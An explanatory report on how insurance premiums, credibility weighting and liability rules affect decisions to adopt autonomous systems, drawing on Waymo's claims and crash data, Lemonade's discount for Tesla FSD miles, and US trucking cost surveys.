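# Insurance pricing and the adoption of autonomous systems

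## How can the price of insurance affect a decision to automate?

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer promises to pay for certain losses that a customer may suffer or cause. In return, the customer pays a premium, the price of the policy for a stated period or amount of use. Firms that run vehicles, aircraft or heavy machinery usually buy such policies, often because a law or a lender requires them to. Autonomous systems can also cause losses. A driverless car can hit a pedestrian, an industrial robot can injure a worker, and an AI agent (an AI system that plans and takes actions in software or the world with little human review) can delete a customer's database. Someone has to pay for these losses, and a firm will want to know roughly how much they could cost before it starts using the system.

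One argument for expecting rapid automation is that machines that fail less often than people should cost less to insure. As evidence of their safety builds up, premiums for automated work should drop, and at some point the savings should lead firms to automate quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that insurance has been the "quiet enabler" of new technology, from maritime trade to nuclear power, because it caps what firms and their investors can lose. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a business interest in that being true. Both claims are hypotheses, and checking them requires knowing what a premium consists of and how large it is compared with a firm's other costs.

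### What goes into a premium

An insurer sells a product without knowing what it will cost to supply. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries (the people who calculate premiums), start from this balance:

Premium = losses + claims-handling costs + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what conditions and at what price. Its expenses include brokers' commissions, advertising, salaries and premium taxes. All the terms on the right are estimates of the future, and past claims are used only to help predict what will happen in the next year.

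The largest part of a premium is usually the expected loss, which is the number of claims per unit of exposure (frequency) multiplied by the average cost of a claim (severity). A unit of exposure might be one car insured for one year, or a hundred dollars of payroll. In Werner and Modlin's example, 2 million units produce 100,000 claims, a frequency of 5%. The claims cost $300 million, or $3,000 each. The expected loss is therefore 5% of $3,000, so an insurer has to collect $150 per unit just to pay claims.

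The premium also includes a charge for profit, which depends on how much capital the insurer holds. Claims may exceed premiums in a bad year, so an insurer keeps a reserve of its investors' money, and the investors expect a return on it. *Premium Foundations*, by Sahasrabuddhe, Frees and Garrido, gives an example in which investors want 12% after tax, tax takes 30% of profit, and the insurer sells two dollars of premium for each dollar of capital. The profit charge is then 8.6% of the premium, or 6.1% after counting interest earned on the capital. Riskier lines of business need more capital, which raises the charge. If the insurer had to hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of premium, the charge after interest would be about 12%.

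Insurers also charge for uncertainty as such. One standard rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely losses scatter around their average. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use a rule that looks at disasters only:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

Here E[L] is the expected loss, θ is a proportional margin, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ sets how heavily the insurer charges for those worst cases. The price can also rise when the probability of loss is unclear, as it is at first for any new machine. In the experiment reported in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, US insurers pricing cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires asked for more when the probability of loss was ambiguous than when it was well specified.

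An invented example puts the pieces together. A firm runs delivery vans with human drivers. Each van has a 10% chance of a claim in a year, and a claim costs the insurer $20,000, so the expected loss is $2,000. The insurer adds $150 for uncertainty and $100 for fixed expenses. Commissions and taxes take 20% of the premium and profit takes 5%, so the $2,250 has to be 75% of the total:

Premium = (expected loss + uncertainty charge + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = $2,250 ÷ 0.75 = $3,000

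Now suppose a self-driving van has half as many claims at the same average cost, but the insurer raises its uncertainty charge to $700 because it has little claims data.

| Per van, per year (invented) | Human driver | Self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Uncertainty charge | $150 | $700 |
| Fixed expenses | $100 | $100 |
| Commissions and taxes (20%) | $600 | $480 |
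| Profit (5%) | $150 | $120 |
| **Premium** | **$3,000** | **$2,400** |

Halving the accident rate has lowered the premium by 20%. With a long record and the old $150 uncertainty charge, the premium would be about $1,670, a discount of 44%. With an uncertainty charge of $1,150, there would be no discount. There would also be little discount if each claim cost twice as much, for example because a minor bump now destroys expensive sensors.

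### What the policy leaves with the buyer

A premium buys cover for only part of a firm's risk. Liability cover pays people whom the policyholder harms, while first-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a wrecked van or a stopped production line. The deductible is the amount of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most that the insurer will pay. For a loss S, a deductible D and a limit C, the insurer pays S − D, but never less than zero or more than C. With a $5,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, a firm would pay $500,000 of the cost of a $1.5 million accident.

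Large firms buy cover in layers. A primary policy might pay the first million, an excess policy the next four million, and so on, often with a different insurer for each layer. Insurers pass on some of their own risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from a policy, and some insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. The firm bears any loss that falls below the deductible, above the top layer or within an exclusion. Choosing to bear a layer of loss is called self-insurance, and some firms set up a subsidiary, called a captive insurer, to do it formally.

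Experience rating adjusts a customer's premium to that customer's past losses. In US workers' compensation, the cover that employers carry for injuries at work, it compares an employer's record with that of the average employer in the same class (Ordoyne, 2020, *Workers Compensation Experience Rating*). Without some such adjustment, an insurer risks adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. When Xu and colleagues simulated a market in which every user of an AI agent pays the same premium, the low-risk users left, the remaining pool became riskier, and the premium rose. The operator of a safe robot faces the same problem if insurers cannot distinguish it from an unsafe one. Deductibles are partly a defence against moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss.

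Premiums also change for reasons unrelated to the machine. In a hard market, insurers offer little cover and charge a lot for it, while in a soft market they compete for customers and prices fall. A full cycle typically lasts six to eight years, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *An insurance soft market landing*, which reported that global commercial rates fell 4% in the second quarter of 2025, the fourth consecutive quarterly fall. A general cut like this adds little incentive to automate, since the human-driven van gets it too. A hard market can add more incentive, even if neither van becomes safer. If all rates rise by 30%, the gap between the two invented vans widens from $600 to $780.

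### Price, availability and conditions

The hidden-trigger claim depends on a premium differential, a gap between what two otherwise similar customers pay because one of them uses a safer or riskier system. Such gaps are ordinary in insurance. Werner and Modlin point out that a steelworker on a high-rise building costs more to cover than an office clerk. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to charge less for safer deployments of AI agents, and operators to improve their systems to get the lower rate. However, the differential has to reach the person who decides whether to automate. If the maker of a self-driving van takes over liability for crashes and recovers the cost in the purchase price, the operator's premium falls but the van costs more, so the operator's total cost may change little.

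The availability of insurance affects the decision differently from its price, because many activities cannot go ahead uninsured, whatever the operator thinks of the risk. The most familiar examples are laws that require motorists to show they can pay for the damage they cause. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists these as financial responsibility laws. Private parties also require insurance. Trout and colleagues note that financiers will not lease aircraft to airlines without adequate insurance, and that electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their exposure to a catastrophe. They also cite the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers abruptly withdrew terrorism cover, and construction projects stopped and airliners stayed on the ground until governments stepped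 in. Trout and colleagues chose these cases to support a thesis, and in the last one the attacks themselves gave builders and passengers other reasons to hold back. Still, where a contract or statute requires cover, an insurer's refusal to provide it prevents the activity from going ahead.

Rather than refuse to cover an automated system, an insurer may attach conditions that the policyholder must meet to collect on a claim. It may require a guard around a robot, human approval of large payments, or equipment certified by a laboratory it trusts. Property insurers helped found one such laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories, in 1894 to test electrical goods that might start fires. Conditions can encourage or discourage automation. A required sensor may encourage it by making the system safer, while paying a required human supervisor may cancel out the expected savings on wages.

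### The adoption test

All of this fits into one inequality. Let S be the yearly operating saving from automating, K the yearly cost of the system (including any equipment or supervision the insurer demands), ΔP the change in the premium, and ΔR the change in expected self-insured losses. A firm that goes by expected costs should automate when

S − ΔP − ΔR > K

A premium cut makes ΔP negative, which strengthens the case for automating. Xu and colleagues give much the same test, under which automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk.

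In the van example, self-driving saves $600 in premium and cuts the expected cost of the $5,000 deductible from $500 a year to $250. Insurance therefore adds $850 to the savings from automating. Suppose that doing without a driver saves $40,000 a year.

| Yearly cost of the system (invented) | Net gain, ignoring insurance | Net gain, with insurance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,850 | Automate either way |
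| $40,500 | −$500 | $350 | Insurance decides |
| $50,000 | −$10,000 | −$9,150 | Keep the driver either way |
| $30,000, but no insurer will cover it | $10,000 | None | No deployment |

The insurance saving changes the decision only if the system costs between $40,000 and $40,850, a range about 2% wide. Better safety data would widen the range, but a firm cannot save more than it now spends on insurance, so even a van that cost nothing to insure would save only $3,500. A premium increase has no such limit, and if insurers refuse cover where it is compulsory, the firm cannot legally use the system, whatever it would save. The size of the current insurance bill therefore matters more to the trigger claim than the percentage discount, which is why trucking, with its cost per mile, is a fairer test than an office.

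The band is much wider where the possible loss is far larger than the value of the job. An AI agent may save a few dollars on a task but be able to delete something worth millions. Xu and colleagues applied their test to a simulated portfolio of such tasks. When the insurer charged nothing for tail risk, every task was worth automating and insuring. When it charged in full for the average of the worst 5% of cases (λ = 1), the share fell to 51.5%. Adding review or other controls where they paid for themselves raised it to 67.5%. The modellers assumed the loss figures and task values, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution. But the results do show that the uncertainty charge can change many decisions even when the agents are no more dangerous.

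The inequality also leaves out fear of ruin. A small firm may turn down a profitable machine because one bad accident would bankrupt it, and will pay more than its expected loss to remove that risk. The enabling argument is most persuasive in this case. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a simulation of 300 firms whose decisions came from a language model. After 300 days, 84.38% of firms were using AI when they could insure against its failures, against 74.97% when they could not. Insurance also reduced average bankruptcies from 4.33 firms to 1.33. The gap in adoption was far larger during the simulation than at the end, averaging 26 to 30 percentage points in each of the three paired runs, so insurance mostly led firms to adopt AI sooner.

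That result is about having cover at all, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a cheaper premium. It also depends on the simulation's design, in which uninsured losses add to a firm's memory of harm, paid claims soften that memory, and moral hazard and adverse selection stay fixed. Yuan and colleagues also cite a field experiment in Ghana, where rainfall insurance led farmers to invest more in risky production. Surveys of business leaders cited by Trout and colleagues suggest a similar effect. About 60% admitted slowing down AI projects for fear of errors, and over 90% wanted insurance made for generative AI. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra in premiums to get it, which suggests they are not waiting for a discount.

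## When does accident data make a self-driving car cheaper to insure?

Motor insurers usually base prices on the driver's age, convictions and past claims, because actuarial studies link a driver's earlier behaviour to the chance of a later accident, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact* (2025) from NAMIC, a trade association of US mutual insurers. The insurer of a driverless car must assess software instead, and has little reason to lower the uncertainty charge until it has enough loss data (records of claims and their cost) matched to the miles driven. The best public record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

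### The Waymo claims study

In December 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, published the first large comparison of driverless cars and human drivers to use insurance claims. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues) counted third-party liability claims, which other people bring against a vehicle's owner or operator, over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. An earlier study had covered only 3.8 million miles. Swiss Re supplied the human baseline, drawn from more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles of driving.

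| Liability claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 90% |

Robotaxis might compare well partly because they are new and well equipped, while the average human-driven car is neither. Di Lillo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which tend to have automatic emergency braking, blind-spot warnings and similar aids. The last column shows that the gap barely narrowed.

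Staff of the two companies wrote the paper together, so it is not an independent check. The headline figures also cover only how often claims occurred, not how much they cost. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) acknowledged that both bodily injury claims were still open when the companies published. Nobody yet knew whether they would settle for a few thousand dollars or a few million. In the same announcement, Chris Moore, president of Apollo ibott, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, called the result "a staggering benchmark" but did not mention a lower price.

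### Crashes and claims

Waymo's cars have since driven more than ten times as far. Its latest crash analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its rates imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers.

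These figures include crashes regardless of who caused them. If a driver runs into the back of a Waymo car at a red light, the crash is counted in Waymo's record, but the other driver's insurer will probably pay. Such cases make up a large part of the record. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of the injury crashes, and the reduction for them is only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. Software can stop its own car from running a red light, but it has less control over whether another driver hits the car from behind.

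This explains why the claims study found such a low rate of injury claims. Waymo had about 0.08 bodily injury claims per million miles in that study, compared with about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in its longer record. The periods and definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most injury crashes produce no claim against the company. A liability insurer could also have to pay for an accident that the crash statistics omit. Waymo's analysis leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its car, but Actuarial Review's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* describes a suit alleging that two Waymo taxis blocked a bike lane and caused a serious injury.

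In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, published an outside check on the crash figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) tried to make the crash reports that companies must send to the federal road safety regulator comparable with police records. Companies had to report almost any contact, including a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident. They concluded that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes.

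That left 64 crashes for Waymo in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than theirs, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

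Both analyses find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use very different human baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive, and both adjustments raise the human figure. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and used the whole urban area. If Waymo's current rate of 0.67 were compared with their four-city average of 1.49, the reduction would be 55% instead of 82%. The lower figure probably understates the reduction, since Waymo reports its crashes more completely than people do. An insurer setting a discount would still have to decide how far to trust each baseline. Claims data help with this because they count actual demands for payment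 for both Waymo and human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate and saves the insurer money even if the car drives no better.

Neither crash comparison includes freeways, where speeds are higher and a single crash may cost much more, so a good record on city streets is not enough for an insurer to price freeway driving. Regulators can also stop the cars regardless of what insurers charge. *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reported that Waymo, which had later begun freeway trips, suspended them in November 2026 after California regulators imposed new restrictions.

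### How much weight nine claims deserve

With only two bodily injury claims, some of the gap could be luck. If claims arrive independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A fleet that averaged 7.22 claims would have two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet that averaged 0.24 would have two or more only 2.5% of the time, so averages between those two figures are compatible with seeing two claims. Dividing both figures by the 26 claims expected of human drivers gives between 1% and 28% of the human rate, a reduction of 72% to 99%. For property damage, the same method gives a reduction of 78% to 95%.

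Even at the cautious end of the range, Waymo's cars had well under a third of the usual injury claims, so luck does not explain the gap. The calculation assumes that the claim rate for human drivers is exact and that Waymo's miles are comparable to theirs, and it applies to the software Waymo was running at the time.

Actuaries ask a different question, which is how far to move a price. They assign a group's own record a weight between 0 and 1, called its credibility, and give the rest to a wider average:

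New rate = Z × the group's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

Under the classical rule, a record has full credibility (Z = 1) when there is a 90% chance that the number of claims will fall within 5% of its true average. For Poisson claims this takes (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or 1,082 claims. A smaller record gets partial weight:

Z = √(n ÷ 1,082)

Here n is the number of claims, and the result depends heavily on which claims are counted. With the 9 property damage claims that Waymo had, Z is 0.09. Multiplying Z by the 88% reduction in claims lowers the rate by 8%. With the 78 claims that human drivers would have had, Z is 0.27 and the rate falls by 24%. The table also shows what the rule would give if the same claim rates had held over all 271.3 million miles, which is an assumption because the later analysis counts crashes rather than claims.

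| Property damage claims | Claims counted (n) | Weight (Z) | Cut in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.3 million miles, observed | 9 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 25.3 million miles, expected | 78 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 271.3 million miles, observed (assumed) | 97 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 271.3 million miles, expected (assumed) | 836 | 0.88 | 78% |

For most groups, it hardly matters whether an insurer bases the weight it gives their record on observed or expected claims, because the two numbers are similar. A fleet of plumbers' vans, for example, has roughly as many claims as an insurer expects. Waymo had about a ninth as many as expected. If the insurer counts observed claims, a fleet's record perversely gets less weight the safer the fleet is. A fleet that drove a billion miles without a claim would have no credibility and get no discount. Waymo would need about 3 billion miles for full weight based on observed claims,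 but only about 350 million based on expected claims, a total it may reach fairly soon.

Expected claims are the better measure for an insurer replacing a human-driven fleet, because the insurer cares about the error in dollars. The typical error on Waymo's nine claims is about three claims, which is only 4% of the usual bill for an expected 78. The stricter count is still reasonable for judging Waymo's own claim rate, since the same error is a third of that rate.

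A Bayesian method avoids the choice. The insurer first writes down what it believed before seeing any data. Suppose it thought that a driverless fleet would on average have the same claim rate as people, give or take some standard deviation s, and suppose it uses a gamma distribution, the usual partner of the Poisson. With k = 1 ÷ s², the best estimate after seeing the data is:

Claim rate relative to humans = (k + 9) ÷ (k + 78)

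| Insurer's starting uncertainty (s) | k | Cut in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 84% |
| 20% | 25 | 67% |
| 10% | 100 | 39% |
| 3.6% | about 780 | 8% |

The last row gives the same 8% discount as the strict classical method. To justify such a small discount, an insurer would have had to be almost sure in advance that the claim rate for driverless cars would be within about 7% of the human rate. There seems to be little reason to believe that about a new kind of driver. An insurer could reasonably start with a pessimistic average claim rate or give less weight to miles driven with older software, and a Bayesian calculation can include both. Even so, on property damage claims alone, the 2024 data seem to support a discount much larger than 8%.

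These percentages apply to one part of the premium. There is less data on bodily injury, and the classical rule would lower the bodily injury rate by only 4% using observed claims, or 14% using expected claims.

### Half price for supervised miles

While Waymo's record was accumulating, Lemonade, a US insurer that sells mostly through an app, announced a discount for Tesla drivers. On 21 January 2026, it said it would charge about half its usual per-mile rate whenever a customer's Tesla was driving with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. The product went on sale in Arizona that month and in Oregon in February.

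FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes, but it is a driver-assistance system, as Collision Repair Mag's *Tesla FSD* notes, and a person has to supervise it. Waymo's cars are driverless, so Waymo's claims record does not support this discount. Supervision also creates risks. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that watching a partly automated car is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

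The policy has a low base charge for a parked car, plus a few cents for each mile. With the owner's permission, Lemonade connects to the Tesla and receives a record of which miles FSD drove, so the customer does not have to report anything. The connection uses Tesla's Fleet API, a data link for outside companies, according to Recamara in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*. Claims Journal reports that Lemonade also uses data on the software version and the precision of the car's sensors to predict risk. The car must have Tesla's fourth-generation hardware or later, and Lemonade promises the same cover whether FSD or the owner is driving.

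This discount lowers the premium for the person who decides whether to use the machine. But it halves only the per-mile charge, so the total bill falls by less than half. A driver who pays a base charge of $360 a year plus 6 cents a mile (invented figures) and covers 12,000 miles would pay $1,080 a year without FSD. If FSD drives half the miles, the bill falls to $900, a saving of 17%, or $15 a month. If FSD drives all of them, the saving is $30 a month. That might encourage an owner who already has FSD to use it more often, but it is less likely to persuade anyone to start paying for FSD.

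Lemonade based the 50% discount on a figure from Tesla. In July 2026 it explained the product to a conference of US state legislators who work on insurance law. Its slides, *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), give two reasons for the discount: Tesla had reported roughly 50% fewer crashes when customers used the self-driving mode, and Lemonade could tell when they were using it. The slides give no mileage, crash count or comparison group. In effect, Lemonade put full weight on Tesla's figure, whereas the classical rule would have put little weight on Waymo's published claims.

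A crash reduction of that size can appear even if the software doesn't make driving safer, because drivers don't switch it on at random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every car has 1 crash per million highway miles and 5 per million city miles, whether a person or the software is driving. Suppose also that owners use FSD mainly on long trips, so 80% of its miles are on highways, compared with 35% of manual miles.

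| (invented) | Highway share | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| FSD | 80% | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 |
| Manual | 35% | 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 5 = 3.6 |

If drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile, it could look twice as safe as human driving without preventing any crashes. Lemonade might still make money on a discount for FSD miles, because highway miles would cost it less in claims. But it would overcharge people who drive themselves on the highway, because the lower claims would come from the type of road rather than from FSD.

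Driver takeovers cause a second problem. If FSD heads for a parked truck and the owner grabs the wheel in time, the near miss does not appear in the crash record. That is acceptable to an insurer, which covers the car and its supervisor together, unless owners stop watching as they come to trust the system. If the owner grabs the wheel too late, the crash may count as a manual one even though the software caused it. To avoid this, Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as automated if a human supervisor had disengaged the system to avoid an imminent collision. Lemonade's slides and product page do not explain how Tesla's comparison treats such crashes.

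Lemonade is in a good position to settle these questions, because it can observe both driving modes in the same cars and match them to its own claims. The highlights of its third-quarter results for 2026, published in November, report that premiums for all its car insurance had grown 63% in a year and that the FSD product was on sale in six states, but they include no claims figures for FSD miles. Premium growth doesn't show whether the FSD product is priced correctly, since a policy that is too cheap also sells well.

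The slides describe filing the discount and getting it approved as "the hurdle". In most US states an insurer must submit its car insurance rates to a regulator. So even a company willing to move early had to expand state by state, and how fast the discount spread depended on more than loss data.

### What other insurers are waiting for

NAMIC was much more cautious in July 2026. According to the summary in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), it held that insurers still need credible loss data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before they can rate automated miles differently from human ones. In a statement to the Senate that February, it had already asked for safety data to be properly validated over time (NAMIC, 2026).

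Insurers have little reason to wait for more data on how often Waymo's cars crash, but they have good reason to wait for it from nearly every other company. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepted that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but considered the federal data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, though Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate because they had no mileage data. An insurer that gave every robotaxi Waymo's discount would invite adverse selection from companies with worse cars.

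The cost of each claim is a better reason for caution. Progressive, one of the largest US motor insurers, warns customers that self-driving cars are unlikely to lower insurance rates and might raise them because repairs are expensive, according to NewsNation's *Self-driving cars*. IIHS also notes that a minor bump can damage costly sensors. If the average repair bill doubled, that would cancel the saving from the 50% fall in crashes that Tesla reported, but the average claim would have to cost more than five times as much to cancel the saving from Waymo's 82% fall. Progressive's warning is therefore more convincing for a privately owned car with driver assistance than for a Waymo. It also applies mainly to cover for the car itself, since a liability insurer pays to repair the other vehicle, which usually has no such sensors.

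Causation is difficult to establish partly because the software driving the car can change overnight. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* points out that an update can alter a fleet's risk in the middle of a policy, for example by making the cars more assertive to shorten trips. An insurer might respond by requiring the operator to disclose each release and by tracking incidents for each software version. However, splitting the record by version leaves fewer claims in each part, which lowers its credibility. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), another trade body, wants insurers to be able to identify the driving systems and software in each vehicle. The principles that APCIA (2026) presented to state legislators also included the freedom to decline cover as well as to price it.

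Insurers also have an older way of rewarding safer cars that doesn't involve premiums. IIHS crash-tests new models and publishes ratings, and manufacturers redesign their cars to earn ratings that appeal to buyers. In 2009 it began rating roofs by pressing a metal plate against one edge. The top rating required a roof to withstand four times the weight of the car, when the federal minimum was 1.5 times. IIHS estimated that a roof of that strength would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury in a single-vehicle rollover by about half compared with one that only met the minimum. Carmakers strengthened their roofs, but the ratings were not the only reason, because the federal government also doubled its minimum for most cars that year. One test is enough for a roof because it changes little after the car leaves the factory, but driving software would need to be rated again as it changed.

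### Who pays when nobody is driving

A discount for safer driving is worth most to whoever would otherwise pay for the crash. That is usually the driver's insurer when a human is driving, but when the car drives itself, the owner, the operator or the manufacturer could have to pay, depending on the law.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its motor insurer pays the victim and may then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can limit its liability if the policyholder tampered with the software or failed to install an update that they knew was critical to safety. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable to the regulator for how an authorised vehicle drives, and it protects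 the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. Because motor insurers pay victims first, British premiums should depend partly on how easily insurers can recover the money from manufacturers.

The United States has no equivalent national rule. An injured person can sue the operator for negligence, or the manufacturer under product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Proving a defect in driving software may take expert witnesses and years of argument. Grande, who argued for NAMIC (2026) that states should keep the power to decide liability, pointed out that one crash can also involve several policies. Goldman Sachs analysts quoted in InsurTech Magazine (2025) expect cover to shift from motor policies towards product liability and cyber insurance. If it does, owners and riders may still pay for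 that insurance through the price of the car or the ride.

That matters less to a company like Waymo, which develops the driving system and also runs the service. A robotaxi operator that self-insures its smaller losses benefits immediately from having fewer crashes, without having to convince an actuary. Suppose a property damage claim costs $6,000 and a bodily injury claim costs $25,000. At the human claim rates in the Swiss Re data, liability claims would cost about 4.4 cents a mile. At Waymo's rates, they would cost 0.4 cents. An operator that bears these losses itself would save the full 4 cents a mile. One that buys insurance priced by a strict classical actuary, who counts only observed claims, would have saved about a quarter of a cent a mile after the first 25.3 million miles.

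Even 4 cents a mile is small compared with the cost of a driver. The $40,000 a year saved in the earlier van example comes to a dollar a mile for a vehicle that covers 40,000 miles a year. Eliminating ordinary claims would save too little to decide whether a robotaxi service is worth running.

Even with fewer accidents, insurers may still face rare, very large losses. In October 2026 a leading underwriter warned that lower injury rates may not curb robotaxi liability losses in US courts, according to Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026). Nuclear verdicts, which are jury awards above about $10 million, are already a serious concern in trucking. In 2025 a Florida jury returned a nine-figure verdict against Tesla over a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. According to Actuarial Review, the driver had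 been inattentive, and the jury found that Tesla's marketing had contributed to a false sense of security. Most of the award was punitive, meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victims. Several US states do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so a company may have to pay them itself.

One award of $100 million, spread over every driverless mile that Waymo had driven by June 2026, would cost 37 cents a mile, more than eight times the cost of ordinary liability claims at human rates in the example above. Such awards may help explain why Goldman Sachs's estimates for autonomous vehicle insurance are so high. Fortune (2025) reported them as around $0.50 a mile in 2025, falling to $0.23 by 2040. The estimates presumably include damage to expensive cars as well as liability, and ordinary injury and property claims could account for only a small part of them. A few hundred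 million safe miles can show that ordinary claims have become rare, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a jury will award $100 million. An insurer that covers such awards has to charge for them however few crashes the cars have.

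## Have insurance costs pushed trucking towards automation?

American trucking companies have complained about the price of insurance for years, and they know what they pay per mile, so the trigger claim can be checked against their costs. The best figures come from an annual survey of carriers (companies that haul freight) by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the research arm of the American Trucking Associations. In July 2026, ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) put the average cost of running a truck in 2025 at $2.336 a mile, the highest in the survey's history. The table breaks down that cost.

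| Cost of running a truck, 2025 | Cents per mile | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pay and benefits | 102.8 | 44% |
| Fuel | 48.2 | 21% |
| Truck and trailer payments | 40.4 | 17% |
| Repair and maintenance | 21.5 | 9% |
| Liability and cargo premiums | 10.6 | 4.5% |
| Tyres | 5.0 | 2% |
| Tolls and everything else | 5.1 | 2% |

The average truck covered about 86,000 miles in the year, so its premiums came to roughly $9,100 and its driver to $88,400.

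### What a 40% cut would save

The most specific forecast of cheaper insurance comes from a study by the consultancy Steer, commissioned by Aurora, which sells a self-driving system for heavy trucks. According to Aurora's *Autonomous Trucking to Put $9 Billion Back in U.S. Consumers’ Pockets Annually* (2026), Steer projected that safer roads would reduce premiums by 40% by 2035.

At 2025 prices, a 40% cut in insurance costs would save 4.2 cents a mile, or 1.8% of the cost of running a truck. Doing without the driver would save up to 24 times as much. CCJ's *Going driverless would drop trucking insurance 40%* (2026) reports that Steer expects automation to lower operating costs by 15% to 25% per mile. That would be 35 to 58 cents at 2025 costs, and insurance would account for about a tenth of the saving.

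Premiums vary widely between carriers, so the next table applies the 40% cut to what fleets of each size paid in 2024, as reported in FreightWaves' *ATRI documents big jump in insurance premiums*.

| Fleet size | Premium, cents per mile | Saving from a 40% cut | Saving as a share of average driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–25 trucks | 20.3 | 8.1 | 7.9% |
| 26–100 | 16.1 | 6.4 | 6.3% |
| 101–250 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 4.0% |
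| 251–1,000 | 10.9 | 4.4 | 4.2% |
| Over 1,000 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.6% |

Small fleets would gain most from cheaper insurance but are least able to afford a driverless truck. An ordinary tractor unit costs about $200,000, and the computers, sensors and software add $125,000 to $150,000, according to Goldman Sachs estimates in Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026). If the equipment lasts a million miles, as Aurora designed its newest kit to do, it costs 12.5 to 15 cents a mile before interest. For the average carrier, a 40% cut in premiums would cover about 30% of that. Aurora expects the new kit to cost half as much as the old one, and halving Goldman's estimated price would save more than the premium cut.

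Premiums make up less than half of what crashes cost the largest fleets. ATRI found that carriers with more than 1,000 trucks paid 7.6 cents a mile in premiums in 2025, plus 5.4 cents in deductibles and self-insured losses and 3.6 cents in litigation expenses. A 40% cut in all three would save 6.6 cents a mile. A truck that never caused a loss would save only 16.6 cents a mile, about a sixth of the cost of a driver.

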